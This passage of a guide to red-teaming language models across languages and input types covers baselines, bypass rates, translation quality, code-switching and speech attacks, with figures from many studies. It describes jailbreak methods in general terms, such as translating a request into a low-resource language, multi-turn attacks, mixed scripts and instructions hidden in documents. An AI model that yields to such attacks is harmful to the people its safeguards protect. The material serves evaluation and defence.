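| Pre-release version with model and system mitigations | Testers can attack refusals and some of the filters together | May lack the launch systems for detecting abuse and enforcing the rules |
| Released product | Has all the safeguards, along with any connected tools | Users may meet a failure before testers do |

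A model with no training after pretraining is hard to test because it gives less helpful answers, and testers may conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability when it only failed to follow the instruction. Testers can avoid this problem without waiting for the safeguards by using a helpful-only model, which follows instructions well. Providing one takes the developer extra work, but some developers may have to give access to such a model anyway. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice for AI asks its signatories to give independent evaluators adequate access, including to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, with exceptions such as when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite reasonable efforts.

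Ahmad and colleagues also warn that early findings may be obsolete by release because the model has gained abilities or safeguards in the meantime. An early violation rate would therefore be misleading if presented as the finished product's rate, but it is still useful as a baseline for comparison. The prompts also remain useful as a regression set. Meta reran attacks that it had developed against early versions of Muse Spark 1.1 and kept out of the training data. They succeeded against the finished model 5.7% of the time, or 2.8% with the system's safeguards switched on.

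Findings about ability are more likely to become outdated in a way that understates risk. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, Muse Spark 1.0 solved 65.4% on a single attempt and the helpful-only variant of version 1.1 solved 92.9%. A team that planned its safeguards around the older result would have underestimated the newer model. The team should repeat the capability tests on a helpful-only version of the model it intends to release.

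### Muse Spark 1.1 in three configurations

Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 with different amounts of protection:

| Configuration | Refusal training | System safeguards | Main use in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 Helpful | No | No | Measuring dangerous abilities |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Yes | No | Measuring the model's own refusals |
| Muse Spark 1.1 System | Yes | Yes | Measuring what users and outside developers get |

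However, the labels are inconsistent. "Muse Spark 1.1" refers to the helpful-only variant in the section on hacking ability, but to the version with refusal training a few pages later. In the summary tables, the column headed "Muse Spark 1.1" includes both the helpful-only variant's 92.9% on Cybench and the full system's 6.9% attack success rate. A reader could easily take these for results from one model that is both highly capable and hard to misuse. Anyone comparing figures from such a report should first write down which configuration each one belongs to.

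Meta used the helpful-only results in deciding whether to rate the model "high risk", which under its rules means that the model's abilities could substantially contribute to a scenario with a catastrophic outcome. For chemical and biological threats, Meta kept the high-risk rating it had given the previous model. The evidence on cybersecurity was mixed. The high Cybench score led to harder tests, in which the model turned only five of 869 known software flaws into working attacks within two hours and completed one of ten simulated network break-ins. Meta could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity, so it adopted the rating as a precaution.

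This obliged the company to add safeguards and test them before release. It trained the model to refuse, added system-level defences, and set up ways to deter persistent abusers and monitor usage over long periods. A small group of outside users got the model before the general launch. The company then rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model in July 2026. The published refusal rates support part of this rating, but readers can't check the monitoring because the company keeps the details secret. With the first Muse Spark, Meta had also switched on its chemical and biological safeguards before a small share of users tried early checkpoints.

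Comparing the results for the model alone with those for the full system shows what the outer safeguards add. Poly-Guard and RedCode test resistance to cyber misuse, and in these tests attackers could use up to ten turns. Meta measured false refusals with its own set of legitimate cybersecurity requests.

| Measure | Model alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, Poly-Guard | 11.2% | 6.9% |
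| Violation rate, RedCode | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| False refusal rate, chat requests | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| False refusal rate, tasks with tools | 4.7% | 9.0% |

The outer safeguards stopped 38% of the attacks that got past the model on Poly-Guard, but none on RedCode. They also nearly doubled the false refusals in tasks with tools. Results for the full system alone would not have shown these effects.

These figures do not show how much the refusal training achieved, because the comparison has no violation rate for the helpful-only variant. If that variant had given harmful answers to 80% of the Poly-Guard attacks, refusal training would account for 69 points of a 73-point fall. If it had done so for only 20% because the tasks were too hard, refusal training would account for 9 points of a 13-point fall. Testing all three configurations on the same attacks would show how much refusal training contributed.

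### GPT-4o's early and deployed scores

OpenAI published two comparisons between an early version of GPT-4o and the deployed one. The first is the voice-identification test described earlier. The second combines two kinds of questions about a speaker. The model should refuse to guess traits a voice can't reveal, such as intelligence, and answer cautiously about traits it can, such as accent.

| Correct behaviour | Early | Deployed |
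|---|---|---|
| Refusing to identify a speaker | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Complying with an acceptable identification request | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Handling questions about a speaker's traits | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The error rate on requests that the model should refuse fell from 17% to 2%. If every error on the acceptable requests was a refusal, the false refusal rate fell from 30% to 17%. Signal-detection separation doubled from about 1.5 to 3.0, while the threshold moved from −0.2 to −0.55. The model became more cautious overall, but false refusals still fell because it also became much better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

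The trait questions have only a single score, so they can't be analyzed this way. If half of them should have been refused, a model that refused everything would score 0.50. The deployed model's 0.84 could then mean that it refused every question it should have and answered 68% of the rest well, or that it refused only 68% of the questions it should have and answered all the rest well.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of test requests either. With 100 of each type, the rise in correct refusals would be well beyond chance, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 23 points. The rise in correct compliance would be less certain, at 1 to 25 points. (The text of the system card gives the two gains as 14 and 12 points, while the scores in its table differ by 15 and 13, probably because of rounding.)

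These gains also don't reliably measure the full effect of safety training. OpenAI calls the early version its "initial model" but doesn't say it had received no safety training. That version already refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, so it had probably received some, and the full effect could be larger than 15 points. But months of other work separate the two versions, and better understanding of speech might explain part of the gain. OpenAI did train the model specifically to refuse voice identification, so that training probably contributed a lot, but only a comparison with a helpful-only version could show how much.

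### Why a baseline in English text is not enough

Imagine that a team tests a helpful-only model in English text and finds a violation rate of 80%. After safety training, the rate is 4% in English text and 12% in Swahili speech. The team never tested Swahili speech before the training, so the 12% could be the result of very different histories:

| Unmeasured rate before training | Change | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
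|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Down 58 points | Most of the safety training carried over | Repair the failures that remain |
| 12% | None | The training had no effect, and the model is too weak in Swahili speech to do more harm | Treat the cell as unprotected and expect more failures as the model improves |
| 3% | Up 9 points | The model learned more Swahili without learning to refuse in it | Add safety training in Swahili speech |

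The effect of safety training in a cell is

effect = violation rate before − violation rate after

with both rates from that cell. Yoon and colleagues use this difference, which they call the Safety Gain, to compare languages. The English baseline supplies the "before" only for English. A comparison between the released model's results in Swahili and English is still useful, since it shows which users are less safe today, but it can't tell the developers why.

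Safety results can be misleading without a check on the model's ability. In a test in Hausa, a West African language, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct looked safe largely because it couldn't write the language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, gave it 500 harmful prompts and, by their count, it refused every one. But a model judge rated the language of 96.2% of these refusals as poor, and Qwen often didn't engage with the prompt at all. On harmless requests, it scored only 0.256 out of 1 for helpfulness.

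The violation rate was useless as a baseline because it was already zero before safety training. After training on Hausa safety data, all four new versions still refused 100% of the harmful prompts. One version, trained on 3,000 examples that people had corrected, wrote better refusals but also refused 40.5% of the harmless requests, up from about 10%. Lemofouet and colleagues call the original their base model, but it had already gone through instruction training, so its results don't show how a model with only pretraining would behave. A baseline in a low-resource language should include harmless requests and a check that the answers make sense.

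Other results confirm that the effect of safety training in English is a poor guide to its effect in other languages. *LSR* (2026) cites earlier research in which safety training cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues also found a large gap in refusals between high-resource and low-resource languages, but in models that had already had instruction training. Their results therefore show where those models are unsafe, but not how much the training helped in each language.

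The side effects of safety training also vary by language, and the pattern differs between models, so a team can't infer it from another model's results. Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in 20,000 training examples, which were ordinary instructions for one and English safety data for the other. A model judge then compared their answers to harmless requests that look suspicious. In English, it preferred the version without safety data 57.9% of the time, so the safety training had made answers less helpful. In Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, it preferred that version 41.6% of the time on average, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to safety training that hardly took effect outside English. But when they compared three larger released models with abliterated copies, the loss of helpfulness was smaller in English than in Korean.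 The judge preferred the copies about 32% of the time in English and about 44% in Korean.

Published multilingual results often lack measurements from before safety training. Meta reports that the full Muse Spark 1.1 system refused 97.7% of dangerous biology requests in English and 96.0% on average across the languages most common on its services. That is good evidence about the product, although an average can hide a weak language. But without matching figures for the helpful-only variant and the model alone, outsiders can't tell whether the refusals in Hindi, for example, come from the model or from the filters. Results for different input types can have the same gap. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's answers were safe 95% of the time in text and 93% of the time when it turned the same tests into synthetic speech. The model was therefore about as safe in speech as in text, but these figures don't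 show how unsafe it was in speech before safety training.

Each cell also needs enough prompts. If the violation rate in a cell falls from 40% to 20% and each measurement used 50 separate prompts, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points. The team can be fairly confident that the model improved, but can't tell by how much. Running the same prompts both times usually narrows the interval. Some of these prompts should be kept out of the safety training, or the later test will mostly measure how well the model learned those particular prompts. The 75% improvement that Microsoft reported for Phi-3 has this weakness.

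No team can run a thorough baseline in every cell before training starts, but it can save the early checkpoint, the helpful-only model, and the settings it used to test them. If a problem turns up in Swahili speech six months later, the team can then measure how the model behaved before safety training.

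## Choosing languages and writing prompts in them

People speak more than 7,000 languages, so a team has to decide which to test thoroughly, which to check quickly and which to leave out. It then needs prompts in the chosen languages. How it gets them can change the result, because badly translated prompts can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Which languages to test

The Frontier Model Forum advises teams to choose languages by risk. Its criteria are the number of speakers, the variety of language families and scripts, the scarcity of data, threats in the region, and how likely attackers are to exploit a language with weak safeguards.

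The number of people who speak a language gives a rough idea of how many a failure could affect, but a developer that knows how many of its users write in each language should use that figure instead. Neither number is a good guide to how much training data a language has. Yoruba, for example, has about 42 million speakers in Nigeria, Benin and Togo but is a low-resource language.

A list based only on number of speakers also tends to contain similar languages. Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian are spoken across much of the world, but they are closely related and share an alphabet, so results in one will probably resemble results in the others. Adding Arabic, Tamil or Amharic would reveal more. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which attacks succeeded 68% of the time on average in languages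 with non-Latin scripts, compared with 41% in English. The script may not be the cause, since many of these languages also have less training data.

Regional threats can justify testing a model in a language with few speakers, for example before an election or during a conflict. Local conditions also affect how dangerous an answer is. The Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on biological materials, where an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help.

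English should stay on the list as the baseline, and because some models fail most often in English.

### Three tiers, and a longer list for attacks

Since no programme can test every language in depth, the Forum's July 2026 brief suggests three tiers of coverage. It doesn't say how many languages or prompts each tier needs, so the last column here is an invented example:

| Tier | The Forum's description | Example |
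|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full capability for high-priority languages, chosen by speakers, presence of dangerous groups, language family, script and available resources | 8 languages with 1,200 prompts each, mostly by native speakers |
| 2 | Basic capability for additional languages | 20 languages with 300 prompts each, translated and then corrected by speakers |
| 3 | A minimum safety floor and targeted research for low-resource languages | 60 languages with 50 prompts each, machine-translated with spot checks |

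This plan has 18,600 prompts, about half of them in eight languages. The 50 prompts in each third-tier language can reveal only large problems. If the model gives harmful answers to 5% of such prompts, the team has a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure, but if the rate is 1%, the chance is only 39%. The third tier also contains the languages in which safety training is least likely to have worked. A team should therefore reserve some of its budget to move a language up a tier when the quick check finds problems.

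The Forum recommends covering more languages when testing for attacks than when testing ordinary use, because an attacker can exploit any language, including one that hardly any customers write in. The attacker doesn't need to speak the language, since anyone can translate a request with a free tool, send it to the model and translate the answer back.

For ordinary users, the team needs to know how safe the model is in each person's own language. An attacker, however, can pick the weakest language or try several. Suppose a request that the model refuses in English has a 10% chance of working in any other language. If the results in each language were independent, an attacker who tried 20 of them would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure would be lower, because a model that refuses a request in one language is more likely to refuse it in another, but an average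 across languages would still understate the risk.

### Ten models in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested how well translation works as an attack on ten widely used models, in English and 78 low-resource languages. The measure in this October study counts only the prompts that a model answered safely in English:

bypass rate = prompts safe in English but unsafe in the other language / prompts safe in English

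Without this condition, the bypass rate would include prompts that already get a harmful answer in English. Mean bypass rates, the share of safe English answers that became unsafe after translation, ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

The study is less useful for deciding which model is safest. Migone calculated the bypass rates with three different ways of conditioning on safety in English, and nine of the ten models changed rank, although not a single answer had changed. An invented example shows how this can happen:

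| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered safely in English | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Unsafe in Hausa, among the model's own safe prompts | 27 of 90 (30%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Unsafe in Hausa, among the 60 prompts both models answered safely | 12 of 60 (20%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

Model A looks worse than B when each is scored only on the prompts it handled safely in English. But A's set includes 30 harder prompts that B failed in English, and most of A's failures in Hausa came from those. A is safer than B on the prompts that both models passed in English. A team that compares models or versions should therefore use the same prompts for all of them and report the plain violation rates in both languages alongside the bypass rate.

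Chance can also inflate the bypass rate, because a model may answer the same prompt differently when asked twice. Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 English prompts safely and answers the other 20 safely half the time. About 90 answers will be safe on the first run. If the team then repeats those 90 prompts in English, about five answers will be unsafe, which gives a "bypass rate" of 5.6% without any translation. Running the English prompts twice shows how much of the measured rate is due to chance.

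Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes the methods of what appears to be the same study. A Welo Data press document (2026) carries Migone's name, and the company sells multilingual testing, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Commercial translation systems translated the prompts, people checked samples, and an automated grader scored more than 210,000 answers. That comes to about 266 prompts per model and language, or 19 in each of 14 harm categories. If six of 19 answers are unsafe, the true rate could be from about 15% to 54%. The study covers many languages, but its estimates for one model in a single harm category and language, such as self-harm in Yoruba, are therefore imprecise.

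According to Welo Data, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo language families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the Indo-European rate were 20%, the rate in the other two would be about 29–32%. Word order made no meaningful difference. In the October paper, however, Migone warns that the ranking of language families, which is broadly similar across models, is hard to separate from translation quality. Some translations had degenerated, and a family could look dangerous partly because its prompts were badly translated. The differences between models in the pattern across families remained after every control.

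Other tests of plain translation found much less. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 75 harmful prompts in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, five in Tagalog and eight each in Swahili and Bengali. Over all five languages, the rate was 9.3%. Because every English answer was safe, this is also a bypass rate, and it is less than half of the lowest mean in the 79-language study. (If Tagalog were as safe as English, a split of five to nothing would still happen about 6% of the time. For eight to nothing, it would be less than 1%.)

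*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) goes further and concludes that simple translation no longer gets around safeguards effectively. Conversations that spread the harmful intent over several turns still worked, with success rates in English from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o mini. The studies used different models, prompts and scoring. For example, Welo Data's prompts included controversial ones as well as plainly harmful ones, which may explain part of the gap. A team therefore has to measure its own model's rate instead of taking one from these studies.

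### Unsafe answers and garbled ones

When a model responds to a harmful request in a language it handles poorly, it may produce nonsense, repeat the prompt or go off topic. These responses aren't refusals, but they don't help an attacker much either. If the only available labels are safe and unsafe, using either one for these responses distorts the results.

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) sorted GPT-4's answers under three labels. "Bypass" meant that the answer encouraged the harm or offered at least one usable step towards it. "Reject" meant a refusal, and "unclear" covered nonsense, misunderstandings and other answers that neither helped nor refused. Replies in which GPT-4 said it didn't understand the language counted as rejections. This is reasonable for an attack test, because the attacker gets nothing, but it credits the model with a protection that will disappear when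 a later version learns the language.

Anyanwu and colleagues dealt with this problem by scoring harm and comprehension separately. They tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with Nigerian languages and is common in everyday conversation. Two native speakers of each language judged whether each answer was harmful, whether it engaged with the request and whether it showed understanding.

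| Model | Violation rate, English | Violation rate, Pidgin | Violation rate, Yoruba | Refused, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 55% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 1% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 0% | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 0% | 28% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

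A model can have a low violation rate because it doesn't understand the prompts. Qwen3 32B had the lowest rate in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the prompts and refused almost none. In Pidgin, which shares many words with English, it understood 87% and its violation rate was 28%. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had a low rate in Yoruba, but it understood nearly every prompt and refused more than half of them.

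GPT-4o mini got worse for a different reason. It understood Yoruba well enough to answer, but its refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba. Anyanwu and colleagues scored a 30% sample of the answers, about 120 per model and language, so the 23-point rise in GPT-4o mini's violation rate has a 95% interval of about 12 to 34 points, and Gemini's 7-point fall could be due to chance.

Dividing the violation rate by the comprehension rate doesn't correct it, because a model can give harmful answers without showing any sign that it understood the prompt. In the table, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but understood only 8%. Anyanwu and colleagues saw this model repeat prompts word for word, which produces a harmful answer when the prompt contains an ethnic insult.

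Refusals probably made the comprehension scores less reliable. GPT-4o mini scored only 50% for comprehension of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of them, and the annotators probably couldn't tell from a one-line refusal whether the model had understood. A team can avoid this problem by measuring comprehension on the harmless requests it already sends to measure false refusals, since a model has no reason to refuse those.

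### Translating, adapting and writing prompts

There are several ways to get prompts in a new language:

| Method | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | The same prompts in dozens of languages, quickly and cheaply | Meaning lost through errors, and harms with no English original |
| Human translation or correction | Accurate meaning, with prompts that are still comparable across languages | Local harms, and the way speakers would phrase the request themselves |
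| Adaptation | Known harms with local names, places and institutions | Harms that were never on the English list |
| Writing by native speakers | Local harms in natural language | An exact match with the prompts in other languages |

Machine translation is most damaging when it changes the request itself. In *Translating Safety*, Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) warn that translated safety prompts can lose their harmful intent or stop making sense. The model then gives a harmless answer, and the team wrongly records that it handled a harmful request safely. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that some types of harm survive translation almost intact while others become distorted or disappear, so poor translation can also change which harm areas look worst.

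*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* reports tests in isiXhosa and isiZulu, two South African languages. Attacks seemed to work less well in these languages than in others, but with human translation instead of Google Translate, success rates rose by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu. Bad translations had made the models look safer than they were. The researchers also discarded many machine-translated conversations that fell below their quality threshold, which a team without such a check would have kept.

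Correcting machine translations costs less than translating from scratch. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset in African languages, annotators checked Google Translate's output for accuracy, naturalness and cultural context. They also checked whether translation had made a safe prompt unsafe or an unsafe one safe. If the budget allows only one check, this last one is the one to keep, because a fluent translation that changes a prompt's intent leaves it mislabeled in the test set.

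A correct translation can still have the stiff wording that linguists call translationese. A model may react differently to such wording than to a message a native speaker would write. The Forum mentions this as one reason to write tests in each language from the start.

Adaptation replaces a prompt's foreign details with local ones. Anyanwu and colleagues adapted 172 of their 400 prompts from existing English datasets, adding Nigerian institutions, ethnic groups, politics and locally available materials. They wrote the other 228 themselves to cover subjects such as political rumours on WhatsApp and stereotypes between Nigerian ethnic groups. In Pidgin, cultural stereotypes and discrimination had the highest violation rate of the four harm areas, at 44%, compared with 27% for harmful instructions. An imported test set with few prompts about Nigerian stereotypes would have missed many of these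 violations.

All 400 prompts were first written in English. A native speaker translated them into Pidgin by hand, but qualified people were scarce for Yoruba, so a Yoruba linguist corrected the output of Google Translate. Some of the difference between the results in the two languages could therefore come from the translation method. The prompts also stated their harmful intent openly in a single message. The results show that most of the models were bad at recognising plain harmful requests in these languages, but not how the models would handle more sophisticated ones.

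Native speakers can write prompts without an English original. For the Aya Red Teaming dataset, paid native speakers of eight languages, including Serbian and Filipino, wrote prompts for a list of harm categories. They added English translations and labelled each harm "global" if people anywhere would recognise it, or "local" if it depends on a particular culture or history. Prompts written separately in each language are harder to compare, but the labels and translations partly make up for this. A red team can compare languages on the global harms, and can run the English translation of a local prompt to see whether the model fails because of the language or the subject.

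Writing prompts natively takes many people. Anyanwu and colleagues cite the Amplify Initiative, in which 155 experts produced 8,091 adversarial queries in seven languages, or about 52 each. At that rate, the 1,200 prompts for one first-tier language in the example above would need 23 experts. Tests on weapons and hacking are harder to staff because the Forum wants people who know both the subject and the language. These tests also create a security problem, because a prompt about a dangerous pathogen can leak through an unvetted translation service, freelance translator or annotation platform.

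A practical programme can combine translated prompts with prompts written by native speakers. The team carefully translates one set into every language, so that it can compare results on the same prompts. Native speakers then write a different set for each language, to test for problems that the translated prompts can't cover. The team needs to calculate violation rates separately for the two sets, because a difference between languages in a pooled rate could come from the prompts as easily as from the model.

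### Harms that a translated test set leaves out

Mustafa and Wu, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that tests of moderation systems often fail to capture harms specific to a culture. Disinformation is one such harm, because false stories are about particular people and disputes. Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Anecdoctoring*, built their prompts from the work of local fact-checkers instead of translating an English list. They collected 9,815 articles about false claims in the United States (in English and Spanish) and India (in English and Hindi). A program grouped related claims into 501 broader stories and mapped the people, places and events in each. A language model then wrote test prompts from these maps, and a researcher who knew the language and region reviewed each prompt.

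The five people named most often in the American stories were all different from the five named most often in the Indian ones. Within each country, the lists for the two languages overlapped strongly. A tester who translated American prompts into Hindi would therefore ask about the wrong people, while Indian prompts would name mostly the right people even in English. For this kind of harm, the test plan should list countries as well as languages, because a false story in Mexico can mean nothing in Spain even though both countries speak Spanish.

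GPT-4o produced the requested disinformation in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on language and country, which left little room for differences between them. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so in 18% of cases for Spanish in the United States and 39% for Hindi. The stories that models refused also differed by country. Many refusals concerned Covid-19, but the American ones also involved wars abroad, and the Indian ones religious conflict. GPT-4o also wrote the attacks, which may have raised its own rate, although attacks written by Llama worked about equally well. Cuevas and colleagues did not run a translated test set for comparison, so they have evidence that local false stories differ, but not that models handle them worse than translated ones.

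The method depends on existing work by fact-checkers. More than 70 countries have usable data, but even Spanish in the United States yielded only 646 claims. Cuevas and colleagues did not try the method in any low-resource language.

Singapore took a more direct approach and asked people from the region to do the testing. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a challenge in late 2024 with the American non-profit Humane Intelligence. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as culture and language came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, and more than 300 people from seven countries joined online. Participants used everyday requests to try to get four models to express stereotypes about social groups in their own countries, and succeeded more than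 1,000 times.

The testers worked in English and eight Asian languages, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* counts successful prompts in both. Any English-speaking tester who knew what to look for could therefore have found some of these harms. A stereotype about a Vietnamese region can appear in English, but a translated British or American list of stereotypes wouldn't include it.

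The figure of 1,000 isn't a violation rate, because participants were trying to elicit violations. The challenge shows that such harms are numerous, but without a translated test set run on the same models, a team can't know how many more failures local testers would find per hour. IMDA has since used the format to test whether AI applications leak data, with over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries (*Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026).

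### Mixed languages, dialects and changed scripts

Most test sets contain one standard language per prompt, in its usual script. Many people don't write like that. A Nigerian may switch between Yoruba and English within a sentence, and a Hindi speaker may type Hindi in Latin letters because it is easier on a phone. Attackers can do the same things on purpose. A test plan should cover at least these classes:

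| Class | What changes | Why safeguards may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed language (code-switching) | Two or more languages or dialects in one message | Filters have mostly learned from text in a single language |
| Changed script (transliteration) | A language in letters other than its usual ones | Filters that look for known words may not match the new spelling, while the model can still read it |
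| Dialect | Regional words, grammar and spelling | Training data and translation tools favour the standard form |
| Foreign text in documents | Instructions hidden in a web page or file that an AI agent reads | Screening may be designed mainly for English |

A model's good result on one class of prompt is weak evidence of how it will do on another. *Minionese*, a benchmark in 18 languages, compares ordinary translation, mixed language, changed script and translationese, and finds a different pattern of weaknesses for each. Mixed-language attacks remained effective even in the languages with the least data, while the effect of changing the script depended on the script. Anyanwu and colleagues cite another study in which mixed-language attacks raised success rates by nearly 47% over English prompts across ten models.

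The Forum advises having native speakers carry out these attacks, but also varying the writers' fluency and knowledge of the subject. An attacker may write a language badly, and testing only with fluent writers won't show how the model responds to that. Ten languages in four forms at two levels of fluency make 80 combinations, before counting harm areas. A team can start with the forms its users write in, which local testers can usually identify, and add the less natural ones to the attack tests.

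The record of each such prompt should include the languages and dialect, and keep the script and spelling exactly as the tester typed them. Software that tidies up text before storing it can erase the feature that made the attack work. The team also needs harmless messages in the same forms, to check that a fix hasn't made the model refuse ordinary questions from people in Lagos.

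## Testing images, speech and video, alone and combined with languages

Prompts in ten languages still test only what happens when people type. Users also talk to models, send photographs and point a camera at things, and harm can arise from these input types in three ways:

| Case | Example | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The same request in another form | A request for a poison recipe, read aloud or shown as a picture of text | Answers to the typed request and to the new form |
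| Harm that appears only in combination | An ordinary question sent with a photograph that makes it dangerous | Answers to the question alone, with this photograph and with a harmless one |
| Harm in the output itself | A reply in an imitation of the user's voice | The sound or picture the model produced, against what the policy allows |

When a test changes only the form of a request, such as from text to speech, the team can reuse its existing prompts and compare the results with those for the typed version. Requests that are harmful only through a combination of inputs have no typed version, so testers have to write them from scratch. For example, "How do I get this open?" becomes harmful when paired with a photograph of a neighbour's back door. Testers also need to pair the question with a harmless photograph to measure false refusals.

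The speaker's voice can also make an ordinary question risky. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) includes spoken requests whose words are harmless but whose speaker sounds like a child. A language model checked each transcript, then a human reviewer confirmed that an adult in a quiet room could ask the question and get a straight answer. These tests were released only as audio because a text version would leave out the speaker's voice. A filter that reads transcripts would miss the risk for the same reason.

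Harm in the output needs its own tests because the words of a reply can be acceptable while its sound is not.

### Reading text tests aloud

The easiest way to test speech is to have a program read existing text tests aloud. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o with its own speech generator, Voice Engine. The company played the audio to the model and scored a transcript of the spoken reply with the same classifier it used for text. It evaluated the sound itself only when a test required it, such as a test for imitated voices.

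| Share of answers | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Not over-refusing | 0.81 | 0.82 |

OpenAI concluded that refusals carried over well from text to speech. The scores support this for clean, synthetic recordings of requests that OpenAI already had as text. The second row also rules out the possibility that the model stayed safe in speech by refusing more. But unsafe answers rose from 5% in text to 7% in speech, a 40% relative increase, and OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used. With 1,000 separate prompts in each form, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 4 percentage points.

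OpenAI lists several limits of the method. The speech generator can garble a prompt, especially one with equations, code or visual formatting, so an apparent failure of the model may be a failure of the generator. Synthetic speech also leaves out much of what occurs in real use, such as unusual intonation, background noise and people talking over each other. A transcript of the reply doesn't record sound effects or a change of voice.

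Accents are another gap. OpenAI partly filled it by generating requests with 27 English voice samples from speakers in a wide range of countries, and found no variation in refusals between voices. This is reassuring about accented English, but the test did not cover regional accents in other languages, such as Hindi.

A team can deliberately restore some of the missing variety. In one part of its test, *VoxSafeBench* pairs each text with a clean recording and with others that vary accent, age, gender, emotion and background sound. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) describes a narrower design, in which a speech generator read 520 harmful requests in six emotions while the speaker's other characteristics stayed the same. This lets testers separate the effect of an emotion such as anger from that of a different voice.

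Results for one model don't reliably predict results for another. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Microsoft's Phi4 tended to give more toxic answers to spoken prompts, while Alibaba's Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to the same prompts in text, although the differences were small.

### Recorded voices in five languages

Few developers publish safety tests of speech in languages other than English. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *RedVox*, searched the public documents for 38 speech models and found such tests for only three (8%): SeaLLMs-Audio, Raon Speech and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. For eight more, the documents described safety tests only in English, and for another three they addressed safety without naming the languages. Some developers may have tested more than they published.

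To test speech with real voices, Savoldi and colleagues asked 52 researchers to record harmful requests and stereotypes in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. In the speech version, a participant read the harmful part aloud and typed a short follow-up question. In the audio version, the whole request was in writing, and the recording contained only silence or background noise. A third version used the written request alone.

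Across eight models, 5.1% of answers in English were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other four languages. All five languages have plenty of training data, so the gap isn't the result of testing obscure languages. The models differed much more from one another, with rates of unsafe answers ranging from 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 to 21.9% for Voxtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Phi-4-Multimodal, whose developers documented safety tests in eight languages, gave unsafe answers 16.1% of the time.

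For most of the open models, adding a recording made the answers less safe, even when it contained no speech. After adjusting for model, language and type of harm, Savoldi and colleagues estimated that the odds of an unsafe or borderline answer to a written request were 0.38 times those for a spoken one, or 0.66 times if the written request came with a silent recording. If a model gave such answers to 20% of spoken requests, it would give them to about 14% of written requests with a silent recording and 9% of written requests alone. A team that tests a speech model only with typed requests may therefore greatly underestimate its violation rate.

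In the speech tests, participants split each request between a spoken statement and a typed question. This complicates the results because the format changed along with the input type. Savoldi and colleagues chose this format because models often misunderstand speech-only instructions, so they didn't test the most natural use of a voice assistant. They also didn't measure false refusals.

As in the Yoruba tests by Anyanwu and colleagues, some answers were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, but 9.9% of its answers were harmless only because of a misunderstanding, and it gave more of these to non-native speakers of English. For five of the eight models, the effect of a non-native accent was negligible or not statistically significant.

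Recording harmful speech is also harder on testers than typing it. Only half of the participants agreed to have their recordings released publicly, and the released Spanish recordings came from just three people. Of those surveyed, 61.5% were uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things. Many worried about being recognised, and more than half felt more responsible for what they said than for what they wrote. Some had trouble finding a private place to record. A programme should therefore ask for consent to record and consent to release separately, and expect to get usable recordings from fewer people than it recruits.

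### Harm in the output

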